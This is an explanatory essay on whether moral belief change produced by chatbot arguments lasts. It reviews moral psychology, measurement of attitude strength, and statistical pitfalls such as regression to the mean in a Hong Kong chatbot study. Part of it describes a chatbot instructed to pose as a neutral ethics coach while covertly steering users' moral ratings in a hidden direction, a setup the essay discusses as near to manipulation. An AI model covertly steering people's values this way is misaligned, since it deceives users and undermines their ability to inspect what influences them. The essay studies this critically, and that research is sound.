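# How durable is moral belief change produced by arguments from AI systems?

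## What is being asked, and what a reader needs to know first

People talk with AI chatbots about moral questions as well as practical ones, and these conversations can change what they say is right or wrong. Psychologists and philosophers want to know how long such changes last and what follows from them. They study this mainly through experiments in which people give a moral rating, talk with a chatbot, and give the rating again straight afterwards. The better studies ask for it once more weeks or months later.

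Maria, a hypothetical participant, eats meat most days. A researcher asks her how wrong it is to eat meat from factory farms, on a scale from 0 (not wrong at all) to 100 (extremely wrong), and she answers 40. She then spends ten minutes with a chatbot, which describes how such farms keep pigs and hens and asks whether she would accept the same treatment for a dog. When the researcher repeats the question, she answers 55. Six months later, she answers 49. The steps before the six-month follow-up are close to those in a real study, *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), which asked 101 people for their views on eating meat before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT-4o.

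Her case raises four questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

- **Did the rating move?** It rose by 15 points. Some of that may have nothing to do with the arguments, since people often answer a little differently when someone asks them the same thing twice, and Maria may have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear.
- **Did it stay moved?** After six months 9 of the 15 points remain. Half a year also holds documentaries, family dinners and other conversations, any of which could have propped the number up or pulled it down.
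- **Did her conduct change?** A rating costs nothing, and giving up bacon does. Psychologists call the conflict between what people think about eating animals and what they eat the "meat paradox", as the philosophers Joshua May and Victor Kumar note in *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption* (2022).
- **Does it matter for a society's values?** One woman's 9 points do not. But a few AI systems talk with a very large number of people, and small shifts in one direction could add up, at the extreme to value lock-in, a state in which one set of values keeps its dominance for a very long time and is hard to revise.

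The answer to the last question could be yes in two ways. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, distinguish between reasoning as a direct cause of moral change in a society, where a great many people each reason their way to a new belief, and reasoning as an indirect cause, where a few people do so and the rest follow because of prestige, law, money or conformity. A chatbot could therefore matter a good deal indirectly even if it changed few people's minds, provided they were people whom others follow.

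Maria's answer expresses a moral belief, which is a belief about what is right, wrong, permitted or required. Much research on persuasion instead measures attitudes, by having people rate how much they support or oppose something, such as a tax on meat.

### How a chatbot comes to argue for a view

The program behind a modern chatbot is a large language model. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The model produces a reply by repeatedly predicting the next fragment and adding it to the text. In a later stage, called post-training, the developers adjust the model using example answers and ratings of its replies, until it answers questions and follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

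A model built this way can argue for or against eating meat. Post-training makes some answers more likely than others, but much depends on instructions from the chatbot's operator, which come before the user's first message and which the user normally never sees. A model told to be helpful will typically answer a question about meat with considerations on more than one side, while the same model told to persuade will choose arguments for one side, answer objections and steer the conversation back to its point.

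*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) includes an instruction of this second sort. The chatbot receives a description of an immoral event and the user's rating of it from 1 to 9. It must try to raise a rating below 5, lower a rating above 5, and move a rating of exactly 5 in a randomly chosen direction. It is to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position", and must not state the direction or ask outright for a different rating.

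This is very different from overt persuasion, in which the AI openly argues for a position. It also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between persuasion and manipulation drawn by Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation works by deceiving them. A user of the "neutral" coach can inspect every reason on the screen, but not the rule that decided which position those reasons would support. Simon cites an experiment in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at getting people to give money, so AI's skill at persuasion is hardly in question any more. But skill at producing a change in ten minutes is poor evidence of how long the change will last.

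### Two senses of "durable"

Psychologists have studied durability for decades under the name of attitude strength. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* sets out the usual scheme, in which a strong attitude is durable and affects thought and behavior. The scheme divides durability into persistence and resistance. Persistence is how much of a change remains after time has passed, which researchers measure by asking people again later. Resistance is how well a changed belief survives opposing arguments, which researchers measure by presenting those arguments and seeing how much of the change is left.

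A belief can persist without being resistant to counterarguments, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose nobody Maria knows ever discusses meat. Her new view could last for years unchallenged, then collapse the first time a cousin who farms tells her his pigs live well. Now suppose a man leaves the same conversation with a ready answer to every objection, and uses those answers on his friends for two weeks. Then he forgets the arguments, every meal around him has meat in it, and he drifts back to his old view although nobody has argued him out of it.

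By the time of a six-month follow-up, some participants will have met counterarguments and some will not, and researchers can't tell which from the later ratings alone. They can isolate resistance to counterarguments only by deliberately challenging participants' beliefs.

Asking people right after the conversation how sure they are may not show whether their new view will last. Researchers had often averaged certainty, importance, knowledge and similar features into a single index of attitude strength, because people who score high on one tend to score high on others. *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength* (Eaton, Majka and Visser, 2008) argues that the right test is whether these features share the same causes and consequences, and often they do not. In one comparison, people who were certain of a policy view and people who found it important were both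 more likely to say they would vote, but only importance predicted who voted. The paper concludes that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for several outcomes that different processes produce. If that is right, the researcher still needs to write to Maria in six months, and to let the cousin have his say, even if she says she feels quite sure.

Persistence also matters for behavior. An attitude that has faded by May can hardly guide what somebody buys in June, and *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* gives this as one reason why stable attitudes predict behavior better than unstable ones.

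### Reading the numbers

Maria's case alone can't show what the conversation did, because we can't observe what her rating would have been without it. A randomized experiment instead compares groups of people assigned by chance. For example, it might randomly assign 200 of 400 volunteers to a chatbot that argues about meat and the other 200 to one that talks about gardening. With groups of that size, random assignment makes them roughly similar in age, diet, temper and everything else about the people, so a sizeable difference between their average ratings afterwards is probably due to the conversation.

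The gardeners are the control group, the people randomly assigned to receive no persuasion. If the average rating rises from 40 to 52 in the persuaded group and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the effect is 9 points, because the rating would have risen 3 points without persuasion. What the control group does instead also matters. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Both groups read a philosophy article, so reading philosophy could not by itself explain a difference in what they later ate.

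A percentage point is one point on a 0 to 100 scale, or a difference of one in a hundred between two percentages. If 30% of the control group and 36% of the persuaded group call eating meat wrong, the difference is 6 percentage points. (It is also an increase of a fifth, and a headline writer may well prefer "20% more".)

Scales differ from study to study, and a standardized effect, written *d* or given in standard deviations (SD), makes them comparable. The researcher divides the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average:

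*d* = (average of the persuaded group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

A difference of 9 points divided by a standard deviation of 30 gives 0.3, as does a difference of 0.6 on a nine-point scale with a standard deviation of 2. This figure can mislead because it also depends on how much people's views vary. Among people who already largely agree, with a standard deviation of 15, the same 9-point difference gives 0.6, although nobody has moved any further.

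All these figures are averages over people. A 9-point effect could mean that everybody moved 9 points, or that one person in five moved 45 points and the rest didn't move. The second pattern looks more like conversion, and there is no reason to assume it would fade in the same way as the first.

### Two expectations about moral argument

Whether you expect Maria's change to last depends partly on what you think moral arguments do to people. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave the best-known sceptical answer in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). It begins with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people who hear it say at once that the two did wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional damage, which the story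 rules out. Many end up saying that they cannot explain why it is wrong but just know that it is, which Haidt calls being "morally dumbfounded".

Haidt explains it with the social intuitionist model, in which a moral judgment comes from an intuition, a sudden sense of good or bad that arrives without any awareness of reasoning steps. Reasoning normally comes afterward, to defend the judgment. In his model, other people can change our judgments in two ways. Just knowing that friends or allies judge something wrong can sway us. Their arguments can sway us too, but he proposes that these work by triggering new intuitions in the listener, and that their logic has little effect. Private reasoning can also override an intuition, but he expects this to be rare and to happen mostly when the intuition is weak. When the intuition is strong, the person usually ends up with a "dual attitude", voicing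 the reasoned view while still having the old intuition.

Haidt's model leads to fairly definite predictions about chatbots, though he did not develop it with them in mind. A dry argument from an AI should do little to change the mind of anyone with a firm feeling about the matter. If their rating does shift, they may have a dual attitude, in which the stated view has changed but the intuition has not. One would then expect the rating to drift back and the person to eat as before. Haidt also warns that making people search for reasons can alter their attitudes temporarily, so an interview with a stranger who challenges every answer may not capture what they really believe. That warning applies well to these experiments. A vivid account of a sow in a crate could have more effect than a dry argument, because it could create a new intuition. A chatbot that someone had come to treat as a friend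 might also gain some of the influence that friends have.

Defenders of moral reasoning dispute the inference that if people cannot give reasons for a judgment, reasons did not produce it. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, define reasoning as forming new beliefs on the basis of old ones, and note that much of this happens quickly and without awareness. People judge an intended harm more harshly than an accident without working through a principle, just as speakers follow grammatical rules they could not state. Dumbfounded people may have reasonably assumed that such acts do harm, and had no answer when an experimenter stipulated that this one did not. The dispute is partly about definition, because Haidt counts a process as reasoning only if some of its steps are conscious, and would classify much of what May and Kumar call unconscious reasoning as intuition.

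The remaining disagreement is about what sustains a change of mind, and May and Kumar have worked through the case of meat. They start from the philosopher James Rachels's argument that causing severe and unnecessary harm to animals is wrong, that eating meat typically causes such harm to animals on factory farms, and that eating meat from those farms is therefore typically wrong. In *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption* they hold that arguments like this can change both attitudes and behavior, but they do not expect the change to last in someone who makes it alone. Someone who likes bacon has a motive to decide later that pigs feel little, or that their pain counts for less. Everyone else at the table is eating it too, which looks like evidence that nothing is wrong. Even the chatbot's question about the dog can backfire, since a person can restore consistency by caring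 less about dogs. May and Kumar think empathy helps people resolve the inconsistency in the animals' favor, and that lasting change needs reasoning with other people.

May and Kumar would therefore predict that an AI's argument can really change belief, that a better argument will change it more, and that the change will erode if the person goes home to a household that never discusses the issue. Haidt's model also predicts erosion after most such conversations, so a rating that falls from 55 to 49 can't show which account is right. One test that could is to keep the emotional content of the conversation fixed and make the argument worse. The effect should shrink markedly if it comes from reasons, and hardly at all if it comes from intuitions. Another is to compare the effects of a dry argument and a vivid description after a delay. On Haidt's account, the description should have the larger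 effect. May and Kumar expect the feeling to fade once the person stops thinking about the suffering animals, unless the person has also taken in the reasons.

In a book with Richmond Campbell, Kumar argues more directly that moral progress lasts longer when it rests on an appreciation of good reasons than when it comes from cultural drift or the influence of prestigious figures. Rehren and Blunden examined the evidence Kumar and Campbell give for the power of such reasoning and found it thin. It consists of three papers on trolley problems, the puzzles about whether to let one person die to save five. In these studies, people's verdicts depend on the order in which they read the cases, which Kumar and Campbell interpret as people making their judgments consistent. There are other explanations, and none of the three papers was designed to test theirs. Verdicts on trolley problems may also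 be a poor guide to how people change their minds about slavery or the treatment of animals.

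## Deciding what counts as a change in moral belief

Maria's rating is one of the things a researcher could ask her for. The table lists five, and a conversation can change one of them without changing the others.

| What the researcher wants | A question for Maria |
| --- | --- |
| A verdict on one case | A farmer keeps a sow in a crate too narrow for her to turn around. How wrong is that? |
| A general principle | Is it wrong to cause animals severe pain for the sake of taste? |
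| Support for a policy | Do you support a tax on meat? |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your answer? |
| Willingness to act | Would you give up meat from factory farms? |

A verdict on a single case is concrete, and everyone judges the same act. But the verdict reflects a participant's moral view only if they accept the case as written. In one trolley problem, pushing a man off a bridge is certain to stop the trolley and save five people. A participant who says not to push him may object to killing him, or may just doubt that a body would stop a trolley. A change in verdict could also be limited to one issue, as it would be if Maria changed her mind only about sow crates.

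General principles cover cases that nobody has put to Maria yet, so a change in one would matter more than a change in her view of one case, particularly to anyone worried about value lock-in. But general principles are easy to agree with. Most people accept that needless suffering is wrong but disagree about what counts as needless. A chatbot could raise Maria's agreement with that principle from 80 to 95 without changing her view of any farm.

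Measuring support for a policy makes results easy to compare with other persuasion research, but that support depends on factual beliefs as well as moral ones. Maria might turn against a meat tax because she learns that it would fall hardest on poor families, even though her view of animals hasn't changed. Moral beliefs can also change without a detectable change in policy support. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an outcome-based chatbot made people weigh outcomes more heavily but had no detectable effect on their support for any of 11 policies.

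Confidence needs its own question because it can change while the verdict stays the same. Maria, for example, might still find eating meat acceptable but have gone from certain to doubtful. An ordinary scale of how wrong a practice is doesn't separate the two, since a move from 70 to 85 could mean that she thinks eating meat is worse or that she is surer it is bad.

Of the things a study can ask about, willingness to act is the closest to conduct. For this reason Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, asked participants whether they would do the harmful thing themselves, whereas many earlier researchers had asked whether it was appropriate. The answers can differ, since someone may think that pushing the man off the footbridge is right but know that she couldn't do it. However, saying that one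 would act requires no more commitment than giving any other rating.

The most convincing result would be a change in several of these measures at once, including verdicts on cases the chatbot never brought up.

### How much moral judgments move without persuasion

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, to see how much their answers would change without any persuasion. In each dilemma, somebody could sacrifice one person to save others, for example by diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with 4 meaning neither. Each person saw the cases in the same order both times, but the researchers changed the characters'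 names so that people would be less likely to remember the stories.

No researcher argued with the participants between ratings, yet 49% of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of ratings, the participant crossed the midpoint, switching between saying the character should act and saying the character should not. Those ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, over half the length of the scale. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Reversals were common across participants, with 54% reversing their verdict on at least one of the six cases. The rate also varied by case. On the gas case, 20% reversed their verdict, but only 8% did so on the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five.

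The correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that they did not help predict them. Psychologists who design tests often treat 0.70 as adequate, though that threshold is only a convention.

To test whether people had changed their minds for good reasons after thinking the cases over, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong analyzed a third round, again about a week later, with 241 of the same people. A reasoned change ought to last, but the odds of a rating changing between the second and third rounds were about three times as high if it had already changed between the first and second. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any case through thought or discussion, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking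 did not predict who would change. These results don't rule out reasoned change, since people are often wrong about why they changed their minds. Some of the changes may also be measurement error from participants who didn't take the task very seriously.

Asking about principles doesn't avoid the problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list published correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 for agreement with general moral statements. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, directly compared verdicts on dilemmas with answers to two questionnaires of general statements and found all three about equally stable.

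In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, twice each. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, gave a different answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time. Their answers changed more often in harder cases, where considerations conflicted, than when nearly every consideration favored one patient. Some participants also seemed to rely on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, a change that came only from taking part in the study.

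### Order effects, even among philosophers

Some of this instability comes from the order in which people judge cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave academics pairs of trolley cases in random order. In Switch, diverting a runaway boxcar saves five people and kills one person on a side track. In Push, saving the five means shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. The share of respondents who rated the two acts as equally good or bad was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. Most of the difference came from Switch, which people judged more harshly if they had just judged a case like Push.

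The respondents included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and the order effect was similar in both groups. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, though there were only 99 of these professors. Half of all respondents were told to reflect and had to wait 15 seconds before each answer. They took about twice as long as the others, and the order of the cases affected them just as much.

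Wording had an even larger effect than order. When philosophers chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, 79% chose the risky one if the options were worded in terms of deaths, compared with 32% if they were worded in terms of lives saved.

The order in which trolley problems were presented affected the answers of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about them no less than those of other philosophers. This is another reason not to rely on people's own reports that their view is settled.

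The evidence on principles is less consistent. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012), the order of the cases affected whether philosophers went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Of those who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. In the 2015 experiment the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not recur. This doesn't show that case order has no effect on whether people endorse principles, because the later experiment also differed in the other cases that people saw.

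The order of cases matters in conversations with AI because the chatbot often chooses which case comes next. If it asks someone to judge the treatment of dogs before the treatment of pigs, it may change their judgment about pigs without offering any argument.

A follow-up therefore needs a control group that answers the same questions, in the same words and order, at the same times as the persuaded group. If 20% of participants have switched sides on some case a month after a chat, and 14% of the control group have too, the chat accounts for only about 6 percentage points. Random switches in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average rating, so averages suffer less from this than counts of converts do. Other influences, such as practice at the task, can push many people the same way, and the researcher can't subtract them if the control group answers only at the start. (Studies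 that recruit people for their extreme views must also allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low first scores to move toward the average the second time.)

### Separating rules from outcomes

A verdict on a dilemma also doesn't show why somebody gave it. If people become more willing to push the hiker after a chat, they may have come to care more about the number of lives saved, or less about the rule against killing. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, adapted process dissociation, a technique from memory research, to distinguish outcome-based ("utilitarian") inclinations from rule-based ("deontological") ones.

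The technique requires two versions of each dilemma. In one, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman, and in the other, only by swerving into a group of children. Someone who cares about outcomes will accept swerving in the first version and reject it in the second, while someone who follows a rule against harming people will reject it in both.

Let *c* be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the harm does not serve the greater good, and *i* the share that the person rejects when it does. The method assumes that outcomes decide the answer with probability *U*. When they don't, which has probability 1 − *U*, the rule against harm leads the person to reject the act with probability *D*. If neither has an effect, the person accepts the harm. Pointless harms can fail on either ground and useful ones only on the second, so

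*c* = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*i* = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U* = *c* − *i*, and rearranging the second gives *D* = *i* / (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects 80% of the pointless harms and 50% of the useful ones has *U* = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and *D* = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71.

Now suppose that after a conversation this person rejects only 30% of the useful harms. The traditional score uses only *i*, so the person would score as more "utilitarian" whatever the value of *c*. If *c* is still 0.8, *U* has risen to 0.5 and *D* has fallen to 0.6. But if *c* has fallen to 0.6, *U* is still 0.3 and *D* has fallen to 0.43. In that case the person's concern for outcomes hasn't changed, but they have become more tolerant of harm.

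The best evidence for the method is that different things affect *U* and *D*. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task lowered only *U*, while arousing empathy raised only *D*. Ludwig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which the two correlated at only 0.10. They add that the meaning of *D* is less clear than that of *U*, because *D* may reflect a gut aversion to harm, conscious attention to a moral rule, or both.

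The calculation makes two strong assumptions. The first is that every dilemma is an equally good test, though one is about the car and another is about killing the young Hitler. The second is that participants agree with researchers about which harms are pointless. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, gave nine of the paired dilemmas to 1,010 people and found reason to doubt the second assumption. More than a quarter accepted torture to prevent a bombing that would only vandalize property. Kunnari and colleagues think it more likely that many of these participants misjudged the stakes than that they saw so little wrong with torture.

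Anything that makes people read the dilemmas more carefully will tend to raise *c*, and with it *U*, without changing anyone's morals. Talking through each dilemma with a chatbot could easily do that.

Kunnari and colleagues also repeatedly split the dilemmas in half at random and compared each person's scores on the two halves. The estimated reliability was about 0.30 for *U* and 0.33 for *D*, which is very poor. When they ran the formulas on random answers from 10,000 simulated people, *U* and *D* correlated strongly with the traditional score, much as they do in real data. Researchers had cited those correlations as support for the method, but the arithmetic alone produces them. *U* and *D* also can't vary independently, because *U* is part of the formula for *D*. That formula is undefined when *U* = 1, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five participants.

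Most of these criticisms concern scores for individuals. Errors partly cancel out when researchers average over a group, so process dissociation is more trustworthy for comparing a persuaded group with a control group than for concluding that one person has become more rule-based. Even for groups, *U* is a narrow measure, since it does not rise with agreement that people have a duty to do as much good as they can, which is central to utilitarianism as philosophers understand it.

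### Do people cling harder to moral views?

Whether a policy attitude expresses a moral belief depends on the person. One voter may oppose a meat tax because groceries are already expensive, and another because she thinks the state has no right to tell people what to eat. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls the second voter's attitude a moral conviction. She identifies moral convictions by asking people how much their position reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong, rather than inferring them from the topic. A person can be certain of a view, or find it important, without holding it as a moral conviction.

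People expect moral views to be stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people regarded decisions based on moral concerns as less flexible than other decisions, and saw leaders who abandoned a moral stand as hypocritical. Someone who changes their moral view in front of others therefore risks looking hypocritical, but someone talking alone with a chatbot may not face that risk.

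Views held with moral conviction seem to resist pressure. In an experiment on torture, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) found that people who opposed it out of moral conviction yielded less to a majority in favor, even after accounting for other measures of attitude strength. Some other difference between people with and without the conviction could still explain this result. Luttrell and colleagues (2016) addressed this by leading randomly chosen participants to see a view they already held as based on morality. A persuasive message then changed those participants' views less than the views of people led to see theirs as based on something else.

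However, Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019) found that people with moralized attitudes resisted practical arguments but were more open to moral ones, which chatbots in these experiments tend to use. Strong convictions are also compatible with the wavering that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recorded, because a person can firmly believe that murder is wrong and still be unsure what to do in the gas dilemma.

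## Checking that the conversation caused the change

A rating can change after a conversation for reasons other than the conversation. Extreme ratings drift back toward the average, participants try to please the researcher or remember their earlier answers, and chance alone can produce a sizeable shift in a small sample. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, is a useful worked example because it claims a large effect and gives enough detail for readers to check the claim.

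Fifty-three young adults went through eight rounds in a laboratory. In each round they read about an event, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment the person responsible deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then gave both ratings again. In four of the rounds the chatbot discussed the event and tried to shift the immorality rating. In the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The rounds came in random order, and each participant's neutral rounds served as the control for their other rounds. Two weeks later, 47 of the 53 rated all eight events again.

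| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The top row has only 26 people because the other 21 never gave a first rating low enough for the chatbot to push them upward. Benjamin Becker, the senior researcher, says in Ming Pao's *AI Era* that the result shows five minutes with an AI can alter a person's moral standards.

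### Regression to the mean

The chatbot had to raise low ratings and lower high ones, so it always argued toward the middle of the scale, where ratings tend to move even without any argument.

This happens because a rating depends partly on a person's usual view and partly on luck, such as a misread sentence or a bad mood. Suppose the average rating is about 6 and we pick out the people who answered 3. Some of them would usually answer 3. Others would usually answer 4 or 5 but happened to go low. They outnumber the people who would usually answer 1 or 2 but happened to go high, because fewer people hold such extreme views. The luck won't repeat when they answer again, so the group's average rises. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* credits the discovery to Francis Galton, who noticed that tall parents had children shorter than themselves. It warns that anyone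 without an equivalent comparison group can easily mistake this kind of change for the effect of a program.

We can estimate how large the drift should be:

expected second rating = average + reliability × (first rating − average)

Reliability is the correlation between two sets of ratings when nothing has happened in between. Participants who stayed to the end gave an average first rating of 6.06. If the reliability is 0.8, people who start at 3.19 should on average answer 6.06 + 0.8 × (3.19 − 6.06) ≈ 3.76 the second time. Their ratings would rise by 0.57 without any persuasion, compared with the observed rise of 1.25. For the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower, the same calculation gives a fall of 0.28, compared with the observed fall of 0.50.

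If reliability is 0.8, regression to the mean accounts for roughly half of the immediate change. But 0.8 is high for a two-week gap. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated dilemmas after about a week, the average correlation was 0.66. At that reliability, regression would account for 0.98 of the 1.48 points by which the low ratings had risen at follow-up, and 0.48 of the 0.67 points by which the high ratings had fallen. These estimates are rough because nobody has measured the reliability of ratings for these eight events, and because the result depends on the average toward which the ratings drift. If that average is 5.58, as in the neutral rounds, a reliability of 0.8 gives an expected rise of 0.48 points for the low ratings and a fall of 0.38 for the high ones.

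Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed that regression to the mean can look like social influence. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, Yu and Chen told the student that the average rating from 200 others was on the screen, hidden inside a black box. A computer had set this average equal to the student's own rating or up to three points above or below it. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again, and a standard analysis found that their ratings had moved toward the averages, which could not have influenced them because they never saw them. Because the scale had limits, high first ratings tended to be paired with lower averages and low ones with higher averages. High ratings also tend to fall when repeated and low ones to rise, so the ratings moved toward the averages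 without any influence. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with matching first ratings, and also when they adjusted for the first rating statistically.

The same people became stricter about some events and more lenient about others, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot caused the change. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. They could have separated the two effects by choosing the direction of persuasion at random. Of the people whose first rating was 3, half would hear the case for a stricter view and half the case for a more lenient one. Regression would raise both halves' ratings equally, so any difference between them would be due to the chatbot. Teng and colleagues did randomize the direction when the first rating was exactly 5, but they do not report those conversations separately.

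### What the supplementary analyses show

Teng and colleagues reply that additional analyses rule out regression to the mean. They sensibly split the neutral rounds by first rating as well, so that they can compare, for example, high ratings that the chatbot tried to lower with high ratings that it left alone, since both sets should regress.

The comparison with matched neutral rounds supports the claim that the conversation caused the change seen right afterward. Ratings moved in the persuasive rounds but not detectably in the neutral ones, with p = 0.045 for the push toward leniency and p = 0.008 for the push toward strictness. A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The strictness comparison includes only about two dozen people.

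Teng and colleagues compare ratings given just after the chat with ratings given two weeks later. High ratings in the neutral rounds fell over the two weeks (p = 0.005), which they recognize as regression to the mean, while ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if the neutral ratings fall while the lowered ratings stay the same, the gap between them shrinks. Suppose both start at 7.5, the chatbot lowers one set to 7.0, and two weeks later that set is still at 7.0 while the other has fallen to 7.2. The effect has shrunk from 0.5 points to 0.2. Similarly, low ratings in the neutral rounds tended to rise, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.120).

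The supplement doesn't report the comparison needed to tell how much of the effect lasted, which is the change from the first rating to the follow-up in persuaded and control ratings that began at the same level. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that the conversation changed ratings immediately, but it doesn't show how much of that change remained after two weeks.

The paper's main measure, a "persuasion index", has a related flaw. It divides each change by the first rating. In the persuasive rounds, a change counts as positive if it is in the direction the chatbot argued for, so a 3 that drifts up to 4 and an 8 that drifts down to 7 both raise the index. In the neutral rounds, only upward changes count as positive, so the same two drifts partly cancel. Regression to the mean alone would produce a higher index in the persuasive rounds. At two weeks, the index was 0.158 in the persuasive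 rounds and 0.030 in the neutral rounds, with p = 0.043 after two outliers were removed. A modest amount of regression could account for such a marginal difference.

Regression to the mean also undermines a comparison that Teng and colleagues draw with human influence. They suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than conformity to other people's opinions, which Huang, Kendrick and Yu found to fade within about three days. That study brought people back at intervals of up to three months, and Yu and Chen report that an apparent conformity effect at three months vanished once the researchers controlled for regression. A shift that still includes regression will look more durable than one that doesn't, because regression doesn't fade with time.

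### Pleasing the researcher

Participants sometimes guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just discussed nepotism for five minutes and then sees the nepotism question again has good reason to suspect that the researcher is interested in whether their answer will change. The neutral rounds can't rule out demand effects, because participants who discussed cats and dogs have less reason to suspect this.

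Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers 0.21 standard deviations in the expected direction. But the effects varied widely, and a new study could plausibly find anything from a moderate effect in the opposite direction (−0.46) to a large one in the expected direction (0.89). *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports tests on 2,254 people, including one with a moral dilemma. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about but did not detectably change their answers. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review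 the evidence and judge that the impact is probably limited and that good design normally deals with it. Where doubt remains, they recommend bounding, in which researchers push participants toward one answer or the other to see how far a wish to please could move the result.

I would expect demand to explain less of the Hong Kong result than regression does.

Teng and colleagues also took the useful precaution of having an experimenter who could not understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and who made sure participants knew this. They have weaker evidence that nobody noticed the persuasion. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing, but a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them. Asking participants what they thought the study was about would have been a more direct test.

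A better control conversation would cover the same event, with a chatbot that gives considerations on both sides. Both groups would then have the same reason to suspect that the researcher was interested in a change. Disguising the follow-up also helps. In Rethink Priorities' *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, researchers randomly assigned people to a documentary about meat or a motivational speech, then sent them a survey 12 days later, presented as a different study. The Hong Kong participants knew from the start that a follow-up was coming.

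### Remembering the first answer

Most people can probably remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier, and some will repeat it to appear consistent, which hides real change. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested how asking a question twice affects results. They ran six well-known political experiments on three samples totaling 13,163 Americans, and randomly assigned participants to answer a question either only after the persuasive material or both before and after it. The estimated effect was smaller when the question was asked twice in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In one sample, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by 11 points on a 100-point scale when the question was asked once, and by 7 points when it was asked twice.

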